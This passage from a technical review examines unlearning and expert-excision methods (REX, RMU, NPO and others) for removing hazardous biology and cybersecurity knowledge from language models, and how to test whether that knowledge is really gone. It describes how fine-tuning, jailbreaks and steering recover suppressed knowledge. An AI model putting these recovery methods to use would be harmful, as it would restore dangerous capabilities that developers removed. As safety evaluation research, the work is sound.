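Δᵢ = (share of target tokens sent to expert i) − (share of general tokens sent to expert i)

In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest Δ, along with the router weights that determine when they are used. Without the subtraction, it would mostly pick experts that are used often on all kinds of text. The copies are called the removable experts, and the originals are called the source experts.

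REX then scales down the source experts, by half for Qwen3.5 on biology. At full strength, they would keep competing with their copies for target text, and setting them to zero would badly damage general performance. An attacker who identified the source experts in a released model might try scaling them back up. Later training also changes these experts, though, and Jin and colleagues don't report whether scaling them back up would restore any knowledge.

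The relocation stage trains only the router and the experts it chooses between. The attention weights, the embeddings and the shared experts stay frozen.

| Training text | Experts the router can choose | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Original and removable | Removable experts and router |
| General | Original only | Original experts and router |

On general text, the program excludes the removable experts before the router chooses, so every token still gets eight experts. The original experts therefore learn to work without the removable ones. Jin and colleagues expect the target knowledge in the original experts to fade, because nothing reinforces it while training on general text keeps changing the same weights.

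"Relocation" is a slightly misleading name for some of these experiments. In four of the six settings, including Qwen3.5 on biology, Jin and colleagues set the learning rate of the removable experts to zero, so these experts learned nothing from the target text and remained exact copies apart from a little random noise. In those settings, REX copied some of the knowledge, weakened the originals and trained the router to favor the copies.

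### Steering the router

Two additional losses teach the router to separate the two kinds of text. The first depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the removable experts. For Qwen3.5 on biology, it is

on target text: 6 · max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: max(0, z − 0.02)

If the removable experts get a quarter of the weight on target text, the penalty is 3. It disappears once they get three quarters.

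A low z on general text doesn't keep the removable experts out altogether, because one of them could still be among the eight chosen experts with a tiny weight. The second loss addresses this on general text:

30 · max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here h is the highest router score of any removable expert, and s is the score of the eighth-ranked original expert. If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the penalty is 1.5, and it falls to zero when s exceeds h by 0.1. The router has to learn to maintain this gap on general text because nothing excludes the removable experts from such text once the model is in use.

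For biology, the removable experts' share of routing weight on target text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On general text, their share was at most about 20%.

Jin and colleagues also tested how much each part of the method matters, using Intern-S2 on biology. With gradient masking alone, the rule REX shares with SGTM, the model scored 68.4% on WMDP after they deleted the removable experts. With the full method, it scored 64.3%. But the full method also lowered the score before deletion, from 84.2% to 79.4%. Deleting the experts lowered the score by about 15 points in both cases, so the parts added in the full method seem to have weakened the target knowledge everywhere without shifting more of it into the removable experts. Every version included the copying and scaling, so the test doesn't show how much those two steps achieve by themselves, and it used one training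 run per version.

### Excision and cleanup

The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on the biology questions of WMDP. After relocation it scored 81.8% with the removable experts and 62.9% without them. Guessing gives 25%, so the model without those experts kept about two thirds of the original's margin over chance. Jin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to knowledge stored in parts that relocation never trains, such as the attention weights and the shared experts.

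To deal with the rest, REX applies RMU to the base. The loss is

L = average over target tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over general tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

where h is the internal state at one early layer, h₀ is the state at the same layer before the cleanup, and u is a fixed random direction of length 1. The first term pushes the states for target text toward a meaningless point, and the second keeps the states for general text where they were. For Qwen3.5, c is 300 and α is 350. Only the experts in layers 7 to 9, including the shared ones, change during the cleanup.

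This reduced the score from 62.9% to 32.4%. RMU probably suppressed the knowledge more than it removed it. It left the other 37 layers unchanged, so any target knowledge in them is still there, but the layers after layer 9 now get scrambled input on target text. The score is also lower than one would expect from a model that lacked the knowledge, since the much smaller filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 40% on the same questions. Jin and colleagues have no filtered model of their own for comparison.

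### What the removable experts contribute

When Jin and colleagues put the experts back into the cleaned base, the score returned to 80.8%. They conclude that the experts store the target knowledge, because the two versions differ only in these experts.

The experts clearly matter, but some of the 48 points may come from knowledge in the base. Before the cleanup, the same experts made a difference of only 19 points, because the base could answer most of the questions without them. The cleanup did not change the experts, but it made the base much worse at using what it knew. When the experts are back in layers 7 to 9, most of the routing weight on target text goes to them and bypasses the scrambled originals. The later layers then receive something closer to their normal input and may be able to use knowledge they already had. Jin and colleagues do not report restoring the experts in only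 those three layers, or in only the other 37, which would help distinguish knowledge stored in the experts from knowledge in the base that they make usable again.

The results for Intern-S2 also suggest that the cleanup hides knowledge. With its removable experts attached, the model scored 79.4% before the cleanup and 61.9% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the score to 78.6%, although Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data. The model can hardly have relearned that much biology from such data, so most of the knowledge that seemed lost was probably still in the model.

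The effect depends on which eight experts are deleted from each layer. As a control, Jin and colleagues kept the removable experts in the relocated Intern-S2 model and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer instead. The average WMDP score over five random choices was 78.9%, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the removable experts. The MMLU score was about 82% in both cases.

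This shows that it matters which experts are deleted, but not that the relocation training matters. A stricter control would delete the source experts from the original model without relocation. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models already have parts that matter much more for one subject than for others. For example, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that zeroing the 10% of neurons most important for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models tested.

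### Whether the removal lasts

A developer would normally fine-tune the model before release. In REX, this happens with the removable experts attached, and the developer deletes them afterwards. Jin and colleagues trained all the weights on 250 million tokens of instruction data. They also fine-tuned the cleaned base without its experts, and a control model that had received the same RMU treatment but no relocation or excision. These are the scores on the biology questions:

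| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After excision alone | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Then fine-tuned with the experts, which are deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Then fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU control after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

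For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning without the experts returned the score almost exactly to its level before the cleanup. The close match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that fine-tuning undid the cleanup and left the effect of the excision in place. But Gemma 4 scored 55.7%, well below its 70.2% after excision alone, so part of the cleanup survived.

The models that went through relocation and excision ended about 16 points below the RMU control in all three cases, a little over a quarter of the original models' margin over chance. This gap is probably the best estimate of what relocation and excision add in biology once ordinary fine-tuning has weakened the cleanup.

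Jin and colleagues emphasise the better results from fine-tuning with the experts attached. They measure how much of the removal survives as

kept share = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score before fine-tuning)

With the experts attached, the kept share was 80% for Qwen3.5, 53% for Intern-S2 and 83% for Gemma 4. The same formula gives 40%, 35% and 51% for the models fine-tuned without their experts.

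Their explanation for the difference is that the router sends text related to the target to the removable experts, so deleting those experts also removes whatever the model learned from that text. This probably contributes, but the fine-tuning data contained little biology to redirect. The toy model points to another possible reason. When the experts are attached, the model already handles such text well, so there is little error for training to reduce by repairing the damage that the cleanup did to the base. Without the experts, repairing that damage is one way to lower the loss.

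Someone who downloads the released model does not get the removable experts. The 42.8% describes that model at release, but if they fine-tune it, the result is closer to the version that returned to 63.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the released model has already been fine-tuned once, and the version in the experiment had not. Jin and colleagues do not report what happens when the released model is fine-tuned again, although they give fine-tuning by outsiders as a reason for wanting removal that lasts.

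An outsider who wanted the target capability would also train on different data. In the appendices, Jin and colleagues never train a model on biology papers to see how quickly the knowledge returns. Their fine-tuning experiments therefore measure how much returns by accident, and an attacker with relevant text could probably recover more.

The kept share was lowest for Intern-S2 both with and without the experts. The technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes training that includes combined text and image data focused on the life sciences, chemistry and materials science. The model may therefore have learned biology in more places or more thoroughly than Qwen3.5, although their original WMDP scores are almost the same.

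### Comparison with nine unlearning methods

Jin and colleagues compared REX with RMU and eight other methods that change a finished model's weights without adding or deleting any part. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on target text, and gradient difference combines this with normal training on general text. WGA and SatImp are weighted forms of gradient ascent, and CEU trains the model toward its own predictions with the correct token left out. NPO (negative preference optimisation) and its variant SimNPO lower the probability of target text more gradually. PDU flattens the model's predictions on target text while limiting the loss on general text.

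Two of them ruined Qwen3.5 in the biology test. Gradient ascent reduced the WMDP score to exactly 25% but also reduced MMLU from 82.4% to 28.1%. CEU hardly changed the WMDP score, while accuracy on school maths problems fell from 85.8% to 3.8%. These are the results for the others:

| Qwen3.5, biology | WMDP before fine-tuning | WMDP after fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX, fine-tuned with the experts | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
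| REX, fine-tuned without the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| PDU | 47.8% | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| SimNPO | 76.4% | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SatImp | 80.4% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| WGA | 80.9% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 82.2% | 81.5% |

Only RMU and PDU had removed much knowledge to begin with, and fine-tuning restored most of it. Before fine-tuning, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings and was at most 5 points above the best usable method in the others. After fine-tuning with the experts attached, it had the lowest score in all six.

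This comparison favours REX, because the other methods have no removable part that could protect the base during fine-tuning. This protection helps a developer who fine-tunes before release, but it does not help after release. When REX was fine-tuned without its experts, it still had the lowest WMDP score in five of the six settings, but its lead in biology over the best alternative shrank from 19–33 points to 5–13.

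None of the nine methods was made for mixture-of-experts models either. In these models, an unlearning method can raise the loss on target text by causing the router to use other experts, which leaves the knowledge intact in the experts that the model no longer uses. *SEUF* (2024) calls this "fake unlearning". It can happen even when the router's weights are frozen, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next layer's router. The rerouting also spreads the damage to experts that had little to do with the target.

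Several methods try to prevent this. SEUF, as Jin and colleagues describe it, changes only the experts most engaged with the target knowledge and trains the router to keep selecting them. *GRIP* (2026) limits how the router can change and measures how much its choice of experts on general text overlaps with the original choice. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) also selects the experts most important for the target, then gives more weight to general text that passes through them. All three leave the edited experts in the model, so fine-tuning might still restore the knowledge. But comparing REX with these methods would be a harder test than comparing it with methods designed for ordinary transformers.

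### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Excision and cleanup lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.2 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57% of this drop. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on these subjects and from 81.7% to 79.0% on everything else. Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 also lost about 20 points on the biology and health subjects. Li and colleagues' unlearning method had a narrower version of this problem. It preserved college biology scores but greatly reduced scores on virology, the MMLU subject closest to the target.

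For Intern-S2, RMU alone reduced the WMDP score to 33.3% but left accuracy on the biology and health subjects at 85.8%. Adding excision lowered that accuracy to 68.2%. Jin and colleagues infer that RMU only suppresses answers to the target questions, while excision also removes related knowledge. Some of this loss is unavoidable if removing a capability means removing the knowledge it depends on, but it is still a large loss for a public model that people might use to ask about medicine or study biology.

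Accuracy on these subjects partly recovered, to 72.8%, in the version of Qwen3.5 fine-tuned with its experts and then excised, although the fine-tuning data had no life-science subsets. This is another sign that the cleanup had suppressed some knowledge that was still in the base.

### Weaker separation in cybersecurity

The original models scored lower on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, at 51% to 59%, and relocation separated cybersecurity knowledge less well. Deleting the experts before the cleanup lowered the score by 14.4 points for Qwen3.5, 12.8 for Intern-S2 and 1.5 for Gemma 4, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

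The amount of target text may be one reason, since the relocation stage used 7 million target tokens for cybersecurity and about 160 million for biology. The removable experts ended up with only 35–47% of the routing weight on target text. Cybersecurity may also be harder to separate because general text covers much of it, as Roland and colleagues found with GRAM.

RMU caused most of the reduction. Without relocation or excision, it lowered the three models' scores to between 30.9% and 31.8%. The full method lowered them to between 26.3% and 29.4%, a further 1.5 to 4.7 points.

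However, the low scores lasted better in cybersecurity than in biology. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the cleaned bases without their experts, all three ended at about 36%, well below their scores after excision alone (43% to 48%), so part of the cleanup had survived. It is unclear why the two subjects differ. The control models with RMU alone also stayed below the originals after fine-tuning, at 37.6% to 44.7%, so relocation and excision explain only part of the lasting drop.

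For cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 was also noticeably weaker after the cleanup, even with its experts reattached, scoring 46.5% compared with 57.6% originally. Fine-tuning raised its score to 50.3%, still 5 points below the original model given the same fine-tuning. Approved users would therefore lose some of the capability they were supposed to keep.

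## What test scores and internal probes can show about absence

After excision and cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored not far above chance on WMDP's biology questions, but ordinary fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge. The low score showed only that the model no longer chose the right answers on that test.

Evaluators can also measure loss on target text, ask for written answers or examine the model's internal states, all without changing its weights. In any of these tests, a model that succeeds more often than guessing and clues in the test can explain has the capability, but a model that fails may lack it, decline to show it, or be too damaged to answer anything.

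### Multiple-choice scores

Guessing gives 25% only on average. With n questions, the standard error of a guessing model's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), which is 1.9 points for 500 questions. The 95% interval is therefore about 25% plus or minus 3.8 points. A model that knows a few answers can easily land in the same range. If it knows a share k of them and guesses the rest, its expected score is

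score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 28.8%, at the top of the interval, corresponds to a k of about 5%, or 25 of the 500 questions. The test can't distinguish that much knowledge from complete ignorance, even if those 25 questions concern the most dangerous step.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score above 25% doesn't always show knowledge, because the answer options can contain clues, such as their length. A low score can also come from damage rather than missing knowledge. A collapsed model that answers "D" to everything scores about 25% if each letter is right equally often. Refusals can push the score lower if the evaluator reads the written answer and counts a refusal as wrong. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so a score well below 25% suggests another cause.

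Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, including RMU, by making simple changes to the prompts. Accuracy rose by as much as 1,750%, which is possible only if it started below about 5.5%. Guessing on a four-choice test would score about 25%, so if the test offered four choices, the model in that case was probably refusing or garbling its answers.

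### Loss on target text

Loss is more sensitive than a test score because every token is a measurement and guessing doesn't set a floor. A hundred virology papers contain perhaps a million tokens, while a test with 500 questions gives only 500 right or wrong answers.

The source of a difference in loss is harder to identify. Suppose 5% of the tokens in virology papers depend on knowledge of virology. If a model's loss rises by 1 on those tokens and stays the same on the rest, its average loss rises by 0.05. The average rises by the same amount if the model becomes slightly worse at English and its loss rises by 0.05 on every token. Measuring the loss on technical terms separately helps, as Rathi and Radford did by leaving non-medical tokens out of their test texts.

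A few extreme predictions can also distort the average. If the probability a model gives to each of 1% of the tokens falls from 10% to one in a million, its average loss rises by 0.115, though the model may only have learned to avoid certain words. Conversely, a model with low loss on virology papers predicts them well but may not be able to plan an experiment.

### Written answers

Asking for a written answer removes the clues in multiple-choice options and is closer to how people use a model. It also takes more work, because someone has to judge every answer, and realistic tasks such as planning a laboratory protocol need expert judges.

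Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, automated the judging. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it WMDP questions in both formats. For the written answers, the prompt included two examples of the expected format, so that badly formatted answers were less likely to be mistaken for missing knowledge. A classifier then decided whether each written answer implied the correct one, and 70% of the original model's answers did.

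The model scored 28% on multiple choice after treatment with NPO and 27% after RMU, but 16% of the RMU model's written answers implied the correct one, compared with 2% of the NPO model's. For ELM, another method, which trains a model to answer like a novice, the figure was 38%. These differences are larger than the sampling error, and a larger classifier and a language model acting as judge gave similar results. However, some questions probably give away part of their answer, so even a model that never had the target data might not score zero.

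NPO damaged the model more than RMU did, so its 2% score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, even though it looks like the more thorough removal. On one question, the NPO model just repeated "@nate". Fan and colleagues examined the scores behind the multiple-choice answers and found that NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, while RMU had left the scores closer to the original and changed their order. The NPO model also did worse on MMLU (46%, compared with 60% for RMU), at following instructions and at solving maths problems.

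Tests can also miss a capability that succeeds only rarely. If a model succeeds at a true rate r, the chance that it fails 300 independent attempts is (1 − r)^300, which is about 5% when r is 1%. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore don't rule out a true rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. These figures assume independent attempts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so 300 answers to three prompts are closer to three independent attempts than to 300.

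### When the measures disagree

In Fan and colleagues' test of RMU, written answers revealed knowledge that multiple choice had missed. Multiple choice can also reveal knowledge that written answers miss. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 77% on Familiarity, Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, which uses GPT-4 to grade how much Harry Potter content appears when the model continues a text.

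On trivia questions, most of the difference disappeared. The fine-tuned model beat the original at writing short answers and did nearly as well at choosing between two answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary, which it needs to continue a story but not to answer "A" or "B".

One format can miss knowledge that another reveals, so it makes sense to try several and keep the highest score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does this with Max-JB, the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.) But the highest of several scores tends to be above 25% even if the model knows nothing. With ten prompts, 500 questions and independent guesses, it would be about 28% on average. The reference model therefore has to be tested with the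 same ten prompts.

Choosing the lowest score instead makes removal look more thorough than it is. For the cybersecurity test, Jin and colleagues evaluated each rival unlearning method after each of ten passes over the data and kept the version with the largest gap between its MMLU and WMDP scores. This gave the rival methods a fair chance, but it may also have slightly overstated how much they removed.

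### Testing for equivalence

An evaluator who compares an ablated model with a filtered reference model usually hopes to find no difference. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this, because a small test will often fail to detect a difference that exists. An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator fixes a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. Let d be the ablated model's score minus the reference model's, and SE its standard error. The evaluator may claim equivalence only if the whole interval

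d ± 1.645 × SE

lies between −δ and δ. This is a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. The upper limit guards against leakage, and the lower limit against suppression or damage.

The margin should depend on the decision. If the target data add 40 points to a model's score, a margin of 4 points means accepting that up to a tenth of that gain may remain.

Short tests can rarely support such a claim. Suppose both models score exactly 34% on 500 questions. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points and the interval runs from −4.9 to 4.9. That is too wide for a margin of 4 points, even though the scores are identical. Passing would take at least 760 questions. Comparing the models question by question is more efficient. If each model is right on 50 questions that the other gets wrong, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and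 the interval to ±3.3, which is within the margin.

Adding questions to a test doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same method differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison of one ablated model with one filtered model has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, however long the test is. The only way to reduce that part of the error is to train with each method several times, using different random seeds. Roland and colleagues trained their smaller models three times and reported 90% intervals, the kind an equivalence test needs. On the children's stories, GRAM and the filtered models differed on removed topics by less than the margin of error, but that doesn't show they are equivalent. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to fit inside a margin chosen beforehand.

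### Controls for the ablation

The target score could also fall after an ablation because the deletion disrupted the network in general. The usual control is to repeat the ablation several times on randomly chosen parts of the same size, as Jin and colleagues did with their experts. If the target score falls only when the chosen module is deleted, the module's size can't explain the fall.

Deleting a random part of equal size is a fairly weak control, because the network may rarely use that part. A better control would match the module's position and its activity on general text. In a model with several modules, an evaluator can also switch off a module for another subject. Even then, other components may compensate for the missing part, so a small effect doesn't show that the part was unimportant.

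Tests of general ability show whether the model still works, but they should include written tasks as well as multiple choice, because NPO did more damage on the written ones. Tests of adjacent subjects show how far the removal spread. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* checks this with "boundary" questions on neighbouring knowledge. Lynch and colleagues tested five subjects close to Harry Potter, including English mythology and the making of the films, and Familiarity had dropped in four of them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure in which words from the target text act as triggers that spoil the model's answers to harmless questions. Some of the harmless test questions should therefore use the target's vocabulary.

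A loss of accuracy in adjacent subjects doesn't prove that a removal went deep, though Jin and colleagues treat it as a sign that it did. On Gemma 4, the separate RMU baseline lowered accuracy on the biology and health subjects to 60.4%, about the same as REX's 59.8%. Fine-tuning then raised that baseline's WMDP score from 29.2% to 60.8%, so the target knowledge was not gone even though the damage had spread to other subjects.

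### Linear probes

Internal tests look for knowledge that never reaches the output. A linear probe takes the internal state h at one layer and computes

probability of "yes" = σ(v · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The evaluator trains v and b on labelled examples and leaves the model alone.

Lynch and colleagues trained such probes at every layer to pick the correct one of two answers to Harry Potter questions. On easy questions, the probes did as well on the fine-tuned model as on the original, and were more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, there was a fairly small gap between the two models. They also tried a method that finds a direction without labels. It gave similar results on easy questions but was less stable across layers, and on hard questions it barely matched the models' own answers.

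*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead uses a decoder that generates text from the internal state at each layer. The decoder could still recover sensitive content across several unlearning methods and three benchmarks, including WMDP. The paper concludes that these methods mostly keep the knowledge from affecting the output without erasing it.

But a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, or doesn't store it at all. One reason is that the probe is itself trained. If h has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels for up to about 4,000 examples, which is more than the 1,239 questions in Lynch and colleagues' set. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on facts left out of its training. The prompt may also contain clues. In the easy questions, the wrong answers had less to do with Harry Potter, so a probe might have learned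 to recognise which answer sounded more like the books. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, so a probe that detects the subject doesn't show that the model has knowledge about it.

Training the same probe on a filtered reference model would show how much of the probe's success comes from such sources. An evaluator can test whether the model uses the information by removing the direction v from the internal state and checking whether the answers change. If they don't, the model probably doesn't use the information at that layer, although an attacker might still be able to.

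Probes can also miss information. Suppose a model's internal state records two features, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. The state determines the answer, but no linear probe can extract it, because no straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A more flexible probe can, but it may be computing the answer itself rather than finding one the model has already computed. A failed probe also doesn't rule out facts that the model retrieves only when a different prompt calls for them.

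*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares a model's internal states before and after unlearning. It defines residual knowledge as the information about the forgotten data that both versions share, and finds that models with more of it tend to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data. This suggests that what probes find often matters in practice. But the original model is the wrong reference for measuring leakage, because some of the shared information may be inferable from general data or present in the prompt, and a model trained on filtered data would have it too.

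### Reading the layers as words

The *logit lens* needs no training. It takes the internal state at a middle layer and applies the model's own final step, which turns that state into probabilities for the next token. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, recovered facts that model editing was supposed to have deleted. They tested only facts that GPT-J knew before the edit, 587 of them in the main test. After each edit, they collected candidate answers by taking either the likely tokens from several layers or the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between one layer and the next. The deleted answer was among 20 candidates 38% of the time, and a single candidate was correct 18% of the time. When the edit had trained the model to give a particular wrong answer,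 the original answer was among the 20 candidates over 99% of the time in this test, but much less often on a second set of facts.

Allowing 20 candidates suits Patil and colleagues' purpose, because an attacker can try 20 passwords. But as a test for absence, it can count a fact as present when the model never learned it. If the question asks for a country, such a model may still have the right one among its 20 most likely tokens. Running the attack on a model that never learned the facts would show how much of the 38% success rate comes from memory rather than guessing.

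Patil and colleagues also showed that an edit can hide a fact from the lens without removing it from the model. When they changed the edit to also flatten the predictions at the middle layers, their internal attacks succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. But rewording the question and sampling 20 answers still recovered the fact 28% of the time.

This makes later results with the lens harder to interpret. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at different depths. Edits at layer 2 damaged the model's states in general, and edits at layer 30 left the target knowledge readable. After edits at layers 9 and 16, recall of the target facts fell to between 1% and 2% in English and Hindi. The paper takes this as confirmation of removal. A low reading rules out the simplest kind of suppression, where the answer is plainly visible until the last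 few layers, but the knowledge could still be present in a form that the final step can't translate into words.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares whole internal states instead. For the same input, the states before and after unlearning pointed in nearly the same direction through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only later. The paper concludes that the knowledge was still largely intact in the earlier layers. That seems likely, but high similarity doesn't rule out the loss of a single fact, because a small difference in direction is enough to encode one. Two states with a cosine of 0.99 are still 8° apart, and the component of one that is perpendicular to the other is 14% of its length.

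### Steering

Steering goes a step further than reading. The evaluator changes the internal state while the model runs and watches whether the capability returns. To remove a direction u of length 1, for example, the program replaces h with

h − (h · u)u

at every position. If unlearning works by adding a signal along u that disrupts later layers, this takes the signal out again.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports an experiment of this kind by Łucki and colleagues. They removed directions from an unlearned model's residual stream, and its score on WMDP's biology questions rose to 64.7%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. They did not change any weights, and deleting a direction can hardly teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have still been in the model. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself produces the answers.

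A failed attempt to restore a capability by removing a suppressing signal is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The evaluator may have picked the wrong direction or layer, or the suppression may not work along a few directions. If a developer has deleted a module from a base model, there may be no suppressing signal to remove, and the model could still hold leaked knowledge that is too incomplete to produce an answer by itself. Fine-tuning can search far more changes than an evaluator could try by hand.

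## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

Fine-tuning should restore blocked knowledge faster than it can teach missing knowledge. Researchers call a test based on this difference a *relearning* test. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a frequent check on unlearning, in which evaluators train either all the weights or a LoRA adapter.

The difference can be large because a single mechanism may block a whole subject. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions, and an unlearning method has taught it to scramble its internal states whenever the subject comes up. Every training example on that subject pushes the model to weaken this scrambling, so ten examples might bring back all 1,000 answers. A model that never knew the answers has to learn them one by one, and ten examples supply only 20 of the 2,000 bits it needs.

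The final score means little by itself, since almost any model will do well after enough training on target text. What matters is the learning curve, compared with that of a filtered reference model under the same fine-tuning. One way to express the difference is

relearning speed-up = (data the filtered model needs to reach a given level) ÷ (data the tested model needs)

By this measure, the RMU model in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment had a speed-up of about 6.5 over the weakly filtered model, and their own SGTM model had a speed-up of about 0.9. Counting the steps to a single loss level can miss differences earlier in fine-tuning. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model both took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's loss, but the SGTM model did worse on biology for the first 150 steps.

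### Recovery from a few examples or unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested how little fine-tuning it takes to undo unlearning. They started from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. One version had gone through RMU and another through NPO. A third had only learned to refuse questions about hazardous topics, which made it a useful comparison. They then trained LoRA adapters on a handful of examples:

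| Fine-tuning data | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 5 target examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| 10 general examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The general examples came from the text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. Łucki and colleagues call this text unrelated, although it can include general biology. After fine-tuning on ten such examples, the RMU model got about 400 more of the 1,273 questions right. Ten examples can hardly have taught it 400 answers, so most of those answers must have been in the model already.

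The same ten examples restored only about two thirds of the accuracy lost to NPO, but 1,000 general examples restored all the lost accuracy in all three versions.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned on ordinary web text, which has even less to do with the target. They tested models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, a method that raises the model's loss on target text. The unlearned models had failed to answer most of the biology questions at all. After 1,000 training steps, the RMU version of Llama-3-8B rose from 10.8% to 72.0% on these questions and the LLMU version from 3.0% to 72.7%, compared with 71.0% before any unlearning. In most of their tests on a related biology benchmark, 100 steps were enough. The model is unlikely to have learned most of the answers to a specialist test from the web text, though some of it must have mentioned biology.

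These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Jin and colleagues' RMU controls and Roland and colleagues' MaxEnt models showed the same pattern in 2026.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on target text has an obvious flaw as a test, which is that the text may teach the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore requires that the fine-tuning data give no direct information about the test questions. The cleanest version of this idea comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

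They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with weights that look no different. In mathematical terms, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, should share no information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect target facts that cannot be inferred from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The unlearning method has to remove both. The evaluator then retrains the model on T and tests it on V. Since the facts in T don't help the model guess those in V, a model that gets V right must have kept those facts.

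Independent facts are hard to find. To get them, Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785, discarding those that resembled each other or tested a skill. Their other sets covered the years of twentieth-century events, groups of unrelated MMLU subjects, and randomly generated birthdays of invented people. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

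They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. They also put the original model through the same retraining, and calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% among versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. On the event years, much of the knowledge still came back even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on other knowledge had fallen to 25%.

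The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which is still about 80% of the original's margin over chance.

The results for the birthdays were different. The people were invented, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model the birthdays by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy on V must also have been below 35%, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays and went through the same kind of retraining. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. A developer who tests an unlearning method on freshly taught facts may therefore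 overestimate how well it works.

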